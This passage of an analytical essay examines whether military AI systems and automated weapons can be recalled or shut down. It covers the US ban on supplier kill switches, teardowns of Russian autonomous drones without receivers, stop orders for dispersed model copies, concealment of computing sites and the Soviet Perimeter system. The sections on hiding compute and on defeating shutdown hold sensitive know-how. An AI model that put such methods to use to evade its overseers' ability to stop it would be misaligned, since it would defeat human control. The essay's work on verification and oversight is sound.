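Read literally, the memorandum's words about approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a supplier must never be able to disable a system, even with permission. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. Under the fact sheet's reading, a supplier could keep some control if the software accepted only changes digitally signed by both the company and the government.

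"Prevent use of" is even vaguer. It plainly covers a remote lock, and it might also cover a refusal trained into the model or a contract term like the two that Anthropic kept. The president told agencies to enforce the policy through "contractual clauses or other means" and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the policy as a ban on "kill switches", with contract termination as the last resort.

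The same paragraph of the memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", which it defines to include the ability to take corrective action. An American commander is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary, so under the policy the state can still disable a system after the supplier has lost the ability to do so.

If only the supplier's engineers know how to shut a system down safely, excluding them could leave nobody able to do it, even if the state has its own switch. Requiring official approval can also delay corrections. If a company discovers at night that its model mistakes a new type of ambulance for a missile launcher, it may have to find an official with the authority to approve a correction while the system goes on proposing targets. An agency can avoid both problems by training its own operators and keeping an official on call.

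### Should the government alone hold the switch?

The first argument for leaving control over shutdown with the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for a decision that gets soldiers killed. A company that disabled targeting software during a battle would also lack the classified information that commanders had. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

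Security is another reason for a state to deny outsiders a shutdown switch, since every extra holder gives an enemy another set of credentials to steal. A company that objects to a government's plans can decline to sell to it, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor.

Critics worry that a government could misuse a system and leave it on. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, but software that carries out every order removes that obstacle, and when the work is secret, courts and legislators may not hear of the abuse for years. Restricting a system to "lawful" uses is also a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional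 rights and privacy. Any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking the same label, as Henderson pointed out, and if every supplier accepts, no company will be left to object.

The argument for government control is convincing for remote switches. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model would not know when to shut it off, so the public would lose little if the switch were removed. The argument is much less convincing against limits that the supplier and the government agree on before delivery. A government that forbids all remote switches could still sign a written ban on mass surveillance. Such a ban cannot make a weapon fail in mid-battle, and it gives officials, judges and journalists a standard to hold the government to.

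### Foreign switches: the F-35 and Nvidia

Buyers fear a supplier's kill switch more when the supplier is in another country. After the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, politicians and commentators in Europe began to ask whether Washington could also ground the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said it was not remote-controlled.

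These denials did not settle the matter, because an F-35 needs continuing support. Most foreign buyers depend on laboratories in the United States to prepare the mission data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. They also need American software updates and spare parts. Without this support the aircraft could still take off, but it would become less likely to survive against a modern air defence and would eventually run out of parts. Israel negotiated the right to install its own systems on its F-35s, which reduces this dependence.

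China raised a similar fear about chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches either and should not have them. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had another motive, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers.

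The regulator pointed to a real debate in Washington about tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate by Tom Cotton in May 2025 and in the House by a bipartisan group, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way of verifying their location. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. This method locates the chip but doesn't stop it. However, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, had also said that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be a foreign off switch.

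| Product | What the buyer feared | What the supplying side answered | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | The company disables it during an operation | No access after delivery | New versions |
| F-35 in Europe | Washington grounds the aircraft | No kill switch | Mission data, updates, spare parts |
| Nvidia H20 in China | Americans track the chips or shut them down | No back doors or kill switches | New chips and software support |

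None of the three buyers has publicly shown that a remote switch exists, but each has a sound reason to depend less on its supplier. China can buy domestic chips, European governments can ask for their own mission data laboratories, and the Pentagon can use several AI suppliers. These steps would all make sense for a state that intended to keep full control of its weapons.

### What vendor lock-out shows about recall

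Vendor lock-out is therefore a weak indicator of a non-recallable programme. If it appeared in, say, 90% of non-recallable programmes and 75% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and observing it would raise the probability that a programme is non-recallable from 5% to about 5.9%. In the United States it is now even weaker evidence, because NSPM-11 requires it of every national security agency. It is also not independent of edge deployment, since a model that runs on the state's own vehicles no longer needs the supplier's servers.

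A contract would be much stronger evidence if it also prevented the buyer's own commanders from stopping the system. It might state that no party, including the government, may halt the system after activation, or require the supplier to destroy the only keys that could authorise a stop order. The clearest sign would be an acceptance test that the system passes by continuing to run after a valid stop order from the state's highest command. A test in which the system ignored only junior officers would instead suggest that the state fears a mutiny.

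Most contracts will not be so explicit, but their terms for the supplier's controls can show who is able to shut the system down. The state has taken over control of shutdown if the supplier must hand over the administrator passwords and signing keys, train military operators to shut the system down, and demonstrate a shutdown within a set number of seconds. If the contract removes the supplier's access without assigning these tasks to anyone, the state may also have lost the ability to shut the system down, perhaps without noticing.

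## Physical evidence: captured weapons and dispersed computing hardware

A captured weapon shows what hardware the factory installed, which may not include an abort receiver even if the contract required one. Ukrainian investigators have taken apart several models of Russian drones that carry AI. Their findings are the best public evidence so far that a state has launched AI weapons its own commanders could not call back.

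### The V2U

On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published its findings on the V2U, a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May, Russia was reportedly launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

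| Part | What HUR found in 2025 | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board | Recognising objects and terrain on board |
| Radio | Modem for the LTE mobile phone network, with a Ukrainian SIM card | Two-way link to an operator |
| Satellite navigation | A single GPS module | Finding its position where nobody is jamming |
| Storage | 128-gigabyte drive | Holding pictures of the terrain |
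| Laser sensor | Pointing downwards | Measuring height, perhaps matching the shape of the ground |

HUR inferred some of these purposes from the parts. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, HUR reasoned that a lone GPS module probably meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. HUR also presumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's main claim, that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself.

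An operator could also fly this version by hand over the mobile network, so an order to break off could in principle reach it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. If the examiners missed nothing, no Russian commander could have recalled those later drones by radio.

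In February 2026, a V2U was again found with a radio. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) describes a Chinese mesh modem, which lets an operator control a distant drone through a chain of nearer ones. The V2U therefore exists in at least three versions, and examining a single wreck is not enough to establish whether V2Us in general can be recalled.

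The evidence comes from a small group of people. Besides HUR, the main examiner is Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash", who inspected recovered V2Us and later became an adviser to the defence minister. None of these accounts gives the number of V2Us the examiners took apart. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is a useful outside analysis of the HUR findings, but not a second examination. Bondar also relies on Ukrainian technical work, along with Russian sources and her own interviews.

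HUR publishes component lists partly to build support for sanctions, as UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack in the center* (2026) reports, so it has a reason to draw attention to American AI chips. It has less reason to invent a missing modem, and it publishes photographs of parts that outsiders can check. Others introduced small errors when copying the findings. HUR called the circuit board a Leetop A203, but Long War Journal and Bondar call it an A603.

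The V2U's behaviour is weaker evidence than its parts. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards parked vehicles and people at a market. He thought the drones had chosen the targets themselves. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved in the attack.

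### The attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station

The Molniya is a much cheaper drone, made of foam and plywood, that civilian volunteers first built in garages. On 1 July 2026 Beskrestnov reported one with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. According to UNIAN's *Плохой знак* ("A Bad Sign"), he had previously recorded this arrangement only on the V2U.

Five days later a Molniya killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded from the wreckage that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick its exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

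The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six that attacked on 6 July was transmitting. The computer module was not encrypted, so the investigators could open the terrain images the drone had used to stay on course. They also read code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times debris from two drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins, but the account of the software still comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three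 Ukrainians* (2026) repeats the same report, so it is not independent support.

Russia could have fitted a radio, since Militarnyi had reported a mesh modem on an updated Molniya in early 2026, months before the attack. Leaving out the receiver therefore looks like a choice, although a shortage of modems or a wish to save weight could have influenced it.

The obvious motive is protection against jamming. Bondar points out that a drone with no link gives the enemy no signal to jam. Such a drone also cannot be recalled. Russia appears to have given up recall on some drones to solve an ordinary military problem. That is poor evidence that it would do the same with a nuclear command system, where a mistake would do far more harm.

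The danger from each drone is also limited. The electric V2U flies for up to an hour at about 60 kilometres per hour, and the Zaporizhzhia drone was heading for a place people had chosen. It had more freedom than an artillery shell but much less than a Harpy searching for radars for nine hours. Within an hour, though, a ceasefire could begin or a bus could pull in at the petrol station.

Specialists disagree about how much independence these weapons have. Bondar wrote in April 2026 that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous system. *Defining Autonomy*, a later CSIS paper she co-wrote, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although Russia has come closest, but it also states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The paper's first claim seems to set a higher standard, under which a weapon receives only a goal and plans everything else.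 A drone that doesn't meet that standard can still be impossible to recall.

### Why the processor is a poor clue

Bondar told the New York Times that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The missing antennas are much better evidence of whether the drone can be recalled, because the same family of modules appears in drones that people control. HUR found Jetson technology in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. UNN reports that an operator guides the Lancet in real time. HUR also found a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed attack drone, along with new video-streaming equipment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio use Jetsons too.

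When HUR announced in August 2026 that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71, contained a Jetson Orin, it claimed only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, as Censor.NET reported in *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. Reports also differ on the packaging date indicated by the chip's markings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* gives March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October.

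### How to examine a captured drone

An examination that is meant to settle whether anyone could have recalled a drone would go roughly as follows:

1. The examiners make the warhead safe and record where the drone fell, its serial numbers and its damage. A crash can tear off an antenna, but it usually leaves a broken cable or an empty socket.
2. They look for every route by which a signal could enter. The V2U of June 2025 had a dual-band wireless adapter as well as its modem, so a missing modem would not have been enough to rule out radio contact. A GPS receiver does not normally count, because it tells the drone where it is and gives commanders no way to send an order.
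3. They trace the wiring from each receiver to the computer, the flight controls and the detonator. A radio that only sends video home cannot deliver an abort.
4. They copy the drone's memory before switching anything on, since starting the computer could erase or change it. If the memory is encrypted and they cannot break the encryption, the remaining evidence is mostly hardware.
5. They search the software for an abort command, a time limit and the lost-link behaviour, and for settings that turn these off.
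6. They run the computer on a bench, feed it recorded camera images and send it orders.
7. They compare the results with other drones of the same model.

A missing receiver is close to conclusive evidence that nobody can recall a drone in flight, even if its manual or contract describes a way to do so. The only doubt is whether the examiners overlooked another way for the drone to receive a message. Beskrestnov thinks V2Us recognise one another by colours painted on their wings, and a drone that can do that could in principle also respond to a visual stop signal. No examiner has reported such a signal, and it would be of little use to a commander 40 kilometres away.

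Finding a receiver in a captured drone is only weak evidence that its operators could have aborted an attack. The software may reject abort commands once the drone has locked onto a target, or the crew may have disabled the function before launch. Testing is difficult because examiners do not have the abort code. If the drone does not respond to their command, it may still respond to one from its owners. Examiners can sometimes resolve this by reading the software, if they can access it.

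Taking a drone apart is more reliable than observing one in flight. Censor.NET's *New enemy tactic* recounts Beskrestnov's May 2026 report that Lancets had begun flying in complete radio silence so that Ukrainian forces could not quickly identify them. A drone that stops transmitting can also still receive signals, so the radio silence of the Zaporizhzhia group would have been weak evidence without the wreckage.

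The number of wrecks examined also matters. If examiners open ten drones of one model and find no receivers, up to 26% of that model could still have them, at 95% confidence, assuming the ten are a random sample. In practice they aren't, because examiners get drones that failed to explode or were shot down. A drone that obeyed an order to turn back would land on the Russian side, so Ukrainian laboratories couldn't count it.

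### Beating the jammer without giving up the link

Several of Russia's other ways to deal with jamming keep a person in contact with the weapon. The simplest is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming does not affect light inside a glass fibre, so the operator keeps a live picture and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* (2025) describes how Russian forces used drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, to threaten every road into three Ukrainian cities. A state can therefore fight effectively under heavy jamming and still keep the ability to abort a strike.

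Bondar explains that the fibre-optic cable adds weight, which reduces the drone's payload and flight time. Calibre Defence adds that each fibre-optic drone needs an operator. A force that is short of trained pilots, or wants to launch hundreds of drones at once, has a practical reason to prefer drones that need no operator.

A second approach is to use radio links that are harder to block. *Ukraine Uncovers Russian Drone That Uses LTE Internet for Remote Attacks* (Litnarovych and Frolova) reports that in August 2025 HUR described another Russian drone that operators control over mobile internet. Mesh modems serve the same purpose.

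On most Molniyas, the operator picks a target and locks onto it, and the onboard computer then follows that object even if the link fails. The operator can no longer withdraw that choice once jamming starts.

| Answer to jamming | Who picks the final target | Can the operator stop the attack after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Operator | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Mobile internet or mesh radio | Operator or computer | Yes, if the link holds and the software obeys |
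| Automatic final approach | Operator | Only until the link fails |
| No receiver | Computer, near a place chosen before launch | No |

Only the last row distinguishes a non-recallable weapon from ordinary anti-jamming engineering, and an examiner can tell it apart from the others by opening the drone. Russia and Ukraine are both exploring it. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, the country has tested AI in occupied Crimea that selects targets independently. Ukrainian engineers have also worked on less drastic measures. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a developer describes software that recognises landmarks such as crossroads and can fly a lost drone either home or onward through the jammed area.

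### Many copies of one model

The same reasoning applies to larger AI models that might sit in a vehicle or a local headquarters. An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters. Engineers can store each one in 4 bits instead of the more usual 16, at some cost in accuracy. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up:

30 billion × 4 bits = 120 billion bits = 15 billion bytes, or about 15 gigabytes

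The 128-gigabyte drive in the V2U could store eight copies of such a file. A one-gigabit-per-second cable could transfer one copy to another machine in two minutes.

Running the model also requires enough working memory to hold the whole file. According to Tom's Hardware, the Jetson Orin NX has 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. The 8-gigabyte version could not hold the model, and the 16-gigabyte version would have only about one gigabyte left for everything else, which is too little for comfortable use. A good laptop or a small server in a command vehicle could run the model easily. According to Bondar, the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an image-recognition model that is tiny by comparison.

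If a model runs in one data centre and every unit connects to it, the staff can stop it for all users by shutting down the servers. If 10,000 devices each hold a copy, a stop order has to reach every device and work on it. If the order works on 99% of them, about 100 copies keep running. Even with only 1,000 devices and a 99.9% chance that the order works on each, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy keeps running, assuming the failures are independent. In war the failures would probably be correlated, since one jammer can cut off a whole brigade at once.

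A state can keep control of scattered copies by making them expire. Each device could, for example, need a new digitally signed permission every day and stop working without it. Headquarters could then shut the system down by withholding new permissions, which jamming could not prevent. But units cut off by the enemy would lose their AI just when they needed it, so commanders would press for longer permissions. If an examiner found that a captured device's permission lasted only hours, that would be good evidence that the state had kept a way to stop the system.

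Edge deployment also hides how many copies of a model exist. The copies are files, which satellite imagery cannot show, and the devices that hold them look like any other small computers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia probably sells hundreds of thousands of Orin NX modules a year, perhaps millions, and they are easy to buy second-hand. An analyst who knew exactly how many modules a country had imported would still not know how many ran a military model.

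### What outsiders can see of large computing sites

Training a large model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines whether a state could hide the sites needed. It estimates that 5,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. It also cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 megawatts each. A site with 5,000 chips would therefore be hard to identify by its power supply alone.

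A state could make its chips harder to detect by spreading them across many sites. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips in one place would need 120 megawatts, which requires a large substation and heavy power lines that satellites can photograph. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would need only 6 megawatts apiece. Splitting a training run this way makes it slower or more expensive, because the sites have to exchange data constantly, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could accept the delay or expense. They also note that the computing work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, each site would need only about 1.5 megawatts to do the same work.

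Cooling is the other obvious trace. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 6-megawatt site has to get rid of about 6 megawatts of heat, even if it is underground. Fans, cooling towers and pipes may be visible from above, and an infrared sensor may detect the warmth. But factories and ordinary data centres also give off heat, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily disguise the extra cooling that AI chips require.

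Burying computers hides them, but the digging leaves tunnel entrances, access roads and heaps of earth, so pictures taken during construction are usually more useful than later ones. A buried site also needs air, power and a way to release heat. If the state reuses an old mine or bunker, there may be little new digging to see.

Backup generators and their fuel supply roughly indicate how long a site could run without the public grid. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 6-megawatt site would use about 36,000 litres a day, and a visible 250,000-litre tank would last about a week. Hospitals and banks also keep generators, and a week's fuel may only mean that the grid is unreliable. Several months' supply, or a private power station at a buried site, would suggest that the owner expects a war.

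None of these features shows whether the state's own leaders can switch the site off. A commander can order the staff to shut down the servers or open the main circuit breaker, but satellite images cannot show whether they would comply. Such protection mainly stops an enemy from halting the work by cutting a power line.

### The argument that rivals will sabotage AI projects

States also have a reason to protect these sites that is unrelated to resisting their own commanders, which is that rivals may attack them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that they would therefore try to stop it. Their methods could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training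 run to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, because each side holds back in the expectation that the other would wreck any attempt to race ahead.

If officials believe even part of this, they will want to disperse, bury and guard their computing sites. They will also have an innocent reason to build in remote places, since an attack there would endanger fewer civilians. A hardened data centre in the desert may therefore belong to a government that fears sabotage but fully intends to keep its own ability to shut its systems down.

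Critics doubt that the stand-off would be stable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while this version requires a state to act beforehand, when a rival's progress is hard to measure. The state might strike too early because of a false alarm, or too late because the decisive advance was a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. Sabotage may only delay a project if its engineers and data survive, and a physical attack on another nuclear power's territory could start the war it was meant to prevent.

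The threat may also be self-defeating, because if states respond by hiding and scattering their chips, their rivals lose sight of the targets. Scher and Thiergart's estimates suggest that this would be feasible for small sites. Supporters can answer that the most advanced projects still tend to use very large sites, and that a rival can learn a lot from spies and hackers without imagery. That answer is stronger for a race to build the most powerful model than for military command software, which could run on much less hardware.

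A government that fears sabotage has an ordinary reason to harden its sites, whichever side of this debate is right. Suppose that 80% of non-recallable programmes and 70% of ordinary ones used hardened sites. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.14, so seeing a hardened site would raise the probability that a programme is non-recallable from 5% to about 5.7%.

Sabotaging a training site would also not affect copies already in use. If a state had installed a command model on several hundred local servers, an enemy who destroyed the data centre would stop it from training the next version but leave the current one running. The state's own leaders would have much the same difficulty withdrawing the model unless each copy had a working receiver or an expiry date.

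## Secrecy around automated command, past and present

Investigators can't recover command software from wreckage, and states rarely describe it in public. Secrecy about it is one of the five proposed signs. The Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to order nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about such systems, because former insiders have since described it and analysts can compare what outsiders saw at the time with what existed.

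### How Perimeter worked

From Brezhnev's time onwards, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, as the journalist David Hoffman explains in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. Bruce Blair, a researcher at Brookings and a former American missile launch officer, described the Soviet answer to this fear in a New York Times article in October 1993. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the system worked like this:

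1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Electronic devices at the station register whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment forms a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
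4. Rockets carrying radio transmitters launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes.
5. The nuclear missiles below receive the order and launch without any action by their local crews.

Blair wrote that a small team at the radio station had to carry out some mechanical procedures, and that everything else was automatic.

Whether anyone could still stop a launch depended on how far the process had gone:

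| Stage | Who could stop a launch |
|---|---|
| Peacetime | The leaders, by leaving the system off |
| Crisis, system on, contact intact | The leaders, by switching it off again |
| Contact lost and explosions detected | Disputed: officers in a bunker, or nobody |
| Command rockets transmitting | Nobody, in Blair's account |

Thompson (2009), who interviewed the retired Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich for Wired, writes that if radar picked up an ambiguous signal in a crisis, Soviet leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

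The leaders could therefore recall Perimeter for as long as they could reach it. The designers intended it to work without them only once they were dead or cut off, but the equipment could not detect which of the two had happened. If a cable failed just as a single nuclear weapon exploded near the station, the system could register both conditions while the leaders were alive and trying to get through. Officers on duty might question such a coincidence, so it matters whether they made the final decision.

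### Was there an automatic trigger?

Soviet insiders gave conflicting answers to John Hines, who interviewed them for a Pentagon contractor. In December 1992 he spoke to Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems. In the National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, Korobushin claims that the system was in place, that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, and that nobody needed to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

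Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, contradicted Korobushin nine months later. Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the sensors, and that two senior officials had approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Surikov's conclusion that the trigger "was never realized".

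General Andrian Danilevich agreed with Surikov that the Soviet Union had stopped developing the automatic version, which it considered too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several interviewees described the trigger as deployed, for activation only in a crisis. One of them, the Communist Party defence adviser Vitalii Kataev, described two ways to launch the command rockets, according to *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010). The leaders could order the launch directly, or they could unblock a mechanism that otherwise kept the sensors from firing anything.

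Hoffman's account reconciles much of this. In an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), he said that Soviet planners had considered full automation but dropped it and instead put duty officers in a buried, globe-shaped bunker. The officers were to launch the command rockets if the leaders had given permission in advance, contact with them had failed and nuclear weapons were exploding.

The evidence favours this version, though not decisively. Korobushin was well placed to know, since he had headed the commission that oversaw the command rocket's flight tests, according to Missilery.info. But he mentioned the system in reply to a question about an American plan to target the Soviet leadership, and told Hines that the plan would have been "futile". He had a reason to make the Soviet deterrent sound formidable. Surikov had less reason to invent a story in which his superiors rejected his own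 design. The records of both conversations are based on notes, so the exact wording is uncertain.

### What American intelligence saw

A command rocket first flew successfully on 26 December 1979, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*. A fuller test followed on 13 November 1984. In Blair's account, the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises Thompson's article, dates the system's entry into service to 1985.

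American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) adds that Western satellites monitored the launch and that people soon forgot it. The Soviet Union often tested missiles, so two launches on one day were almost no evidence that one missile had ordered the other to fly. The 40-minute gap also made the link harder to notice, whether or not anyone intended that.

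The radio signal between the two missiles would have been much better evidence, but it is not publicly known whether American listening posts recorded it or, if they did, whether anyone understood it. Even an analyst who recognised the signal and knew every detail of the Soviet rocket would not have known whether an officer or a sensor triggered its launch. The United States had kept its own radio-carrying rockets on alert since the 1960s, and people gave the orders to launch those.

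Outsiders learned about Perimeter through interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Blair conducted such interviews, and American officials confirmed key details. Some people in Washington therefore knew something about the system by 1993, but it is unclear how much they had understood while the Soviet Union existed. Korobushin had described it to the Pentagon's contractor ten months before Blair's article appeared. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, did not publish the contractor's interviews until 2009.

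The news made little impression at first. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists considered Blair's claim unlikely but by no means impossible. *Life Imitates Cold War Art*, a news item of the time, reported that the CIA and the Pentagon refused to comment. A journalist at Slate was startled to find the story in a book review years later. Thompson's article, reproduced in Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reports that former top officials at the State Department and the White House had never heard of it.

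American analysts may have known something that these officials did not. But nearly 14 years passed between the command rocket's first successful flight and Blair's article, and outsiders still disagree about whether a person made the final decision. An analyst looking for hidden command software today should expect at least as much difficulty, because software can be tested without launching anything.

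### Why hide a deterrent?

A machine cannot deter an attacker who does not know it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without telling the United States. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's response to Thompson's article, takes its title from a line in the film.

Thompson's Soviet sources explained that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own leaders. Those leaders would have had little time to act, according to Korobushin's figures. Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before the first warhead landed, but radar could confirm it only about 14 minutes before. If the leadership then took ten minutes to decide, and the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, less than four minutes would remain.

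A leader in that position can launch because of a false alarm, or wait during a real attack and lose the ability to respond. Perimeter was supposed to let him wait until he was sure, because retaliation would follow even if he was killed. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of Thompson's interviewees, Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". Only the Soviet leaders needed to know about the system for it to serve that purpose.

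Surikov's testimony gives this account some support. He told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. A reliable way to retaliate would have weakened that reason for striking first. But Korobushin thought the available minutes were more than enough. Yarynich had served in the missile forces and the General Staff, and people who have worked on such a system may prefer to remember it as a safety device. Turning the system on during a crisis was also dangerous, and Blair judged that the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose at such times.

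Security explains part of the secrecy. An enemy who knew where the radio station was could destroy it, and one who knew the signals could try to jam them. But a government can announce that a system exists and still conceal where it is. The Soviet habit of classifying almost everything military may account for the rest. Soviet leaders may also have assumed that the United States already expected retaliation and did not need to know about another way of ordering it. If the automatic trigger never entered service, they had less to announce.

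None of these explanations involves a commitment that an adversary is supposed to see, so an analyst can infer something about motive from secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst considers it equally likely that a state built its system as a commitment or for some other reason, and that 10% of states seeking commitment would hide the system, compared with 80% of the others. Learning that the state hid it lowers the probability of the commitment motive from 50% to about 11%. Only that motive requires a system no commander can stop, so secrecy is slight evidence that the state did not deliberately build one.

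The value of secrecy depends on whom the state is hiding the system from. A state could tell its adversary privately and hide the system only from its own public, which would preserve the deterrent. A ruler who fears a coup would hide the controls from his own officers. A state may also later reveal a system it built in secret and use it as a public threat. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, existed and was on duty, and in 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it during a public quarrel with Donald Trump.

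### Eisenhower's secret instructions

The United States dealt with the same fear through pre-delegation, in which a president gives military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach him. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry".

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower first gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. Under those instructions, described in Burr (2001), the commanders of the bomber force, of American forces in Europe and of the Atlantic fleet were among those who could order a nuclear response if they could not reach the president or had no time to consult him. The permitted cases included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major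 assault on large American forces abroad. The instructions did not generally distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad, so the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone.

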